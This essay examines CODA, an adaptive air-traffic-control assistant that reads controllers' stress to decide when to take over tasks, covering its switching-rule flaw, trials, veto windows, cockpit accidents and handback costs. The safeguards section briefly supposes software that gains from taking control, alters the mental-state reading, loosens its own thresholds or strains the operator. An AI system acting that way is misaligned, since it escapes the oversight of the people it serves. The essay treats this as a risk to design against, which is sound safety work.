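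### A strained controller in a quiet sector

Suppose that a controller on a quiet night shift has just had bad news from home. Traffic and task load are both at 1, now and in the forecast, but the sensing software confidently rates the controller's mental state at 3. The highest score is

max(1, 1, 3) = 3

This score of 3 is the maximum, so it crosses any threshold that a score can cross. After the minimum waiting times, CODA moves to Proactive-Light and then to Proactive-Strong. The stress reading alone has widened the system's authority, although the controller has hardly any work to hand over.

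The designers evidently didn't intend this. They write that a high mental-state score can support a stronger mode when traffic or task load "also indicate demand", and all three are high in their example of a move to Proactive-Strong. Their formula leaves that condition out. The confidence check doesn't replace it, because it tests how reliable the reading is, not whether the controller is strained. In heavy traffic, a confident reading that the controller is calm would also let CODA enter Proactive-Strong.

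One way to repair the rule is to keep using the highest score to decide when to enter Proactive-Light, but to require both a mental-state score of at least 2.5 and a traffic or task-load score of at least 2.5 for Proactive-Strong.

| Situation | Traffic, task load, mental state | Mode under the highest-score rule | Mode with two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sector, strained controller | 1, 1, 3 | Proactive-Strong | Proactive-Light |
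| Busy sector, strained controller | 3, 2, 3 | Proactive-Strong | Proactive-Strong |
| Busy sector, calm controller | 3, 3, 1 | Proactive-Strong | Proactive-Light |

With two conditions, the strained controller in the quiet sector gets an offer of help and can ignore it. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that an overloaded controller in heavy traffic has to approve every transfer if the calm reading is wrong. A designer who worries more about that case could let traffic or task load enable Proactive-Strong without the mental-state score. This would still prevent the takeover in the quiet sector.

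A reviewer can check every case, because six ratings with three levels each make only 3⁶ = 729 combinations. With equal weights and a threshold of 2.5, the highest-score rule allows Proactive-Strong in 513 of them, and in 108 of those the mental-state score is the only one high enough. Requiring both conditions leaves 135. Some combinations are much more common than others, so these counts are not probabilities, but a reviewer who made them would have seen the gap between the formula and the designers' description. The designers reduced the 729 combinations to a decision tree, at most four questions deep, so that people could inspect the policy.

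### What controllers said and what a trial found

The designers held three workshops between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight participants were controllers who worked as instructors, each with more than 15 years of experience. They liked the idea of handing over routine tasks but wanted to know what CODA was doing with them. They also wanted several minutes' notice before a mode change. They asked for very little information about their own mental state, saying that an alert with the word "FATIGUE" would be enough if details were available on request. Most of the specific objections came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended, so they are useful warnings but don't show what controllers in general think.

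An experiment supports the request for less information. When Vogl and colleagues gave army aviators a panel that showed the software's workload estimate and its thresholds, the aviators' workload went up and they monitored their instruments less well. Overall results were best when the aviators had no panel and received suggestions they could refuse. Showing operators the reading all the time, even as a safeguard, takes up attention they need for their work.

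Four controllers tested a CODA prototype in simulated traffic in Madrid in March 2025. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reports less stress and fatigue, better situational awareness, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Workload did not change significantly, and Bonelli attributes this to the controllers having to learn the system and monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. CODA's own July 2025 announcement nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. With only four participants, the trial is weak evidence for either account.

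For technical reasons, the prototype also handed over more than the design allows, giving the AI whole flights instead of small support tasks. In its more autonomous setting, it assigned flights automatically, though the controller could take them back. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the list of protected tasks works.

Bonelli found that the forecasts of workload and fatigue were reasonably good, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States*, likewise conclude that their simulations only "partially validate" the forecasting model's initial settings. A forecast that changes too little can keep CODA in Proactive-Light after the controller has calmed down. If the predicted level stays at 3 when the controller's level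 has dropped to 1, equal weights give a score of 2, which is high enough under the thresholds above.

Nobody yet knows how much the mental-state reading contributes. Since CODA can run without it, researchers could find out by giving controllers the same traffic with the reading switched on and off.

### Five safeguards

CODA includes some protections that would suit any system that reads its operator, and lacks others.

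| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Position in CODA |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensing software | The software that takes tasks alters the reading to gain control | The design has separate modules |
| Thresholds that the acting software can't change | The software comes to need less and less evidence for a takeover | The designers recommend settings that others can audit |
| A reading may prompt a warning or a safe stop, but not wider authority | A false reading transfers control | The highest-score rule doesn't meet this |
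| Logs | Nobody can work out afterwards why control passed | The design records transfers and their reasons |
| Outside testing | Designers overlook mistakes in their own rule | The project's partners ran the trial themselves |

The Madrid trial tested the prototype as a whole, so it can't show that any one of these protections works. No experiment seems to have tested them against software that gains from taking control and tries to get around them. The best evidence is for a simpler protection, letting the operator refuse, although Vogl and colleagues tested it with a trigger that used no body signals.

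Separating the modules helps most if the sensing software has no information about who has the task and no incentive to change it. CODA's switching rule receives only a level and a confidence estimate from the sensing software, so it can't select a body signal that would justify a takeover. But even with separate modules, software with an incentive to take control could leave the hardest work to the person and cause real strain.

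Limiting the reading to warnings and safe stops is a stronger safeguard because it works even if the reading is wrong or somebody has tampered with it. A false alarm could still stop a car needlessly, but it couldn't give the car's software permission to keep driving. This safeguard requires a safe way to stop, which a sector full of aircraft doesn't have. The nearest equivalent there is to alert a supervisor, as controllers suggested in the workshops. The supervisor could then split the sector between two controllers, which reduces the workload without giving the software any control.

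A log should include the scores, the threshold crossed, the notice to the controller, any refusal, and what happened next. Even a complete log can't show whether the controller would have coped without help. Researchers could estimate this in a simulator by having the software record when it would have taken a task but not take it. If controllers managed well in 70 of 100 such cases, about 70% of the takeovers would have been unnecessary.

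Outside testers could start by entering combinations such as 1, 1, 3. They could also run the system on another controller's recorded signals, which is called a yoked comparison. If the system helped just as much as it did with the operator's own signals, the operator could stop wearing the sensors.

### How long a veto takes

The designers first proposed a veto window of 5 seconds. Controllers called this "much too short" and said that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. For comparison, Inagaki notes that pilots are supposed to start following a collision-avoidance instruction within 5 seconds. But that instruction is a command such as "climb", and pilots have practised the response. A controller who receives a notice from CODA has to find the flight, remember what they had planned for it, and judge whether the transfer would interfere.

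The controller may also be talking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller spends half the time in radio exchanges of 10 seconds each and can't look at a notice until the exchange ends. After that, a calm controller needs 4 seconds to read and answer the notice, and a strained one needs 8. The table gives the share of notices that each could veto in time.

| Veto window | Calm controller | Strained controller |
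|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 55% | 0% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 60% |
| 15 seconds | 100% | 85% |

The strained controller can't veto anything within the 5-second window, even when the radio is silent. Proactive-Strong would then take control, with no veto, from the people whose strain the software had measured correctly.

A longer window delays CODA's help, but that matters little because CODA takes only non-urgent tasks. If a task can't wait 15 seconds, it probably shouldn't be on the list. The controllers also asked to be able to take back a task CODA had not yet begun, and the design now allows this. Once CODA has begun, the controller can still resume the task but has to correct any unwanted result through normal procedures.

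### Pushing against the autopilot

A veto button helps only if the operator knows there is something to veto. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was hand-flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, in which the automation abandons the landing and climbs. The crew then engaged the autopilot with that mode still active. The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent, while the autopilot moved the horizontal tail to raise the nose.

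On most aircraft a firm push on the column would disconnect the autopilot, but on this one, in this mode, it did not. The harder the first officer pushed, the more the autopilot adjusted the tail to compensate. After about half a minute the crew switched the autopilot off, but the tail stayed close to its nose-up limit. When engine thrust increased, the nose rose steeply, the aircraft stalled, and 264 of the 271 people aboard died. Airbus had offered a modification that would have let a push disconnect the autopilot, but the airline had not yet installed it.

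The first officer had refused the climb in the most natural way. People under stress fall back on natural actions, so a system should accept them as a refusal and not require the correct button. Designers also have to guard against accidental inputs. In 1972, a nudge to the control column probably switched off the altitude hold of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami without the crew noticing, and the aircraft descended into the Everglades. A deliberate push should therefore end the takeover, and a clear signal should confirm this.

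When the pilots at Nagoya switched off the autopilot after that half-minute, the aircraft's tail was still in a position that none of them had chosen. The pilots of the 737 MAX likewise had to deal with what MCAS had done to their aircraft. A handback should return the task in a condition that a person can manage, or at least warn the person when it does not.

Inagaki describes a crash with the opposite fault. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a warning that they were about to hit a mountain. They applied maximum thrust at once but forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that the automation should have retracted the brakes, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes at the same time. In both accidents, an earlier setting worked against what the pilots were trying to do.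 Software could have detected the contradiction from the controls, without estimating anyone's stress, and favoured the pilots' most recent deliberate action.

### Taking the task back

CODA lets the controller end a takeover at any time by reclaiming the task or returning to Manual, whatever the mental-state score. A confused controller can therefore sometimes take back a task too soon. Since the tasks are minor, that risk is worth accepting to ensure that a wrong reading can't keep a competent controller from their work.

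Software that ends a takeover on its own needs tighter limits, because the person may not be ready to resume the task. It should offer the task back and keep doing it until the person accepts. A sensor failure is a good reason for the software to stop taking new tasks, but not to return its current ones to a controller who may still be overloaded. A supervisor should also be able to end a takeover, in case the automation is doing badly and the controller can't end it.

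Even a handback the person expects takes effort. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) had 40 people do simulated cockpit tasks for 20 minutes while one task, tracking a target, switched between manual and automatic control every five minutes. Their pupils were significantly larger in the 30 seconds after a switch than in the 30 seconds before, but the difference was not significant when Rowan compared the full minute before and after. The extra effort therefore seems to last about half a minute.

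Performance did not change significantly around the switches, so people apparently made up for the disruption by working harder. The pupil measurements warrant some caution because the left pupil was also slightly larger under low workload than under high, the reverse of what mental effort should produce. But participants' own workload ratings didn't show this reversal, and Rowan concluded that designers should count the switch itself as an additional task.

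If each switch requires 30 seconds of extra effort, a takeover and its handback require a total of one minute. That is worthwhile for ten minutes of relief but not for one. The extra effort could also register as a new overload and start the back-and-forth switching that Scallen and colleagues described. To prevent this, designers could have the software ignore its mental-state readings for at least 30 seconds after every switch, or set CODA's minimum time well above that.
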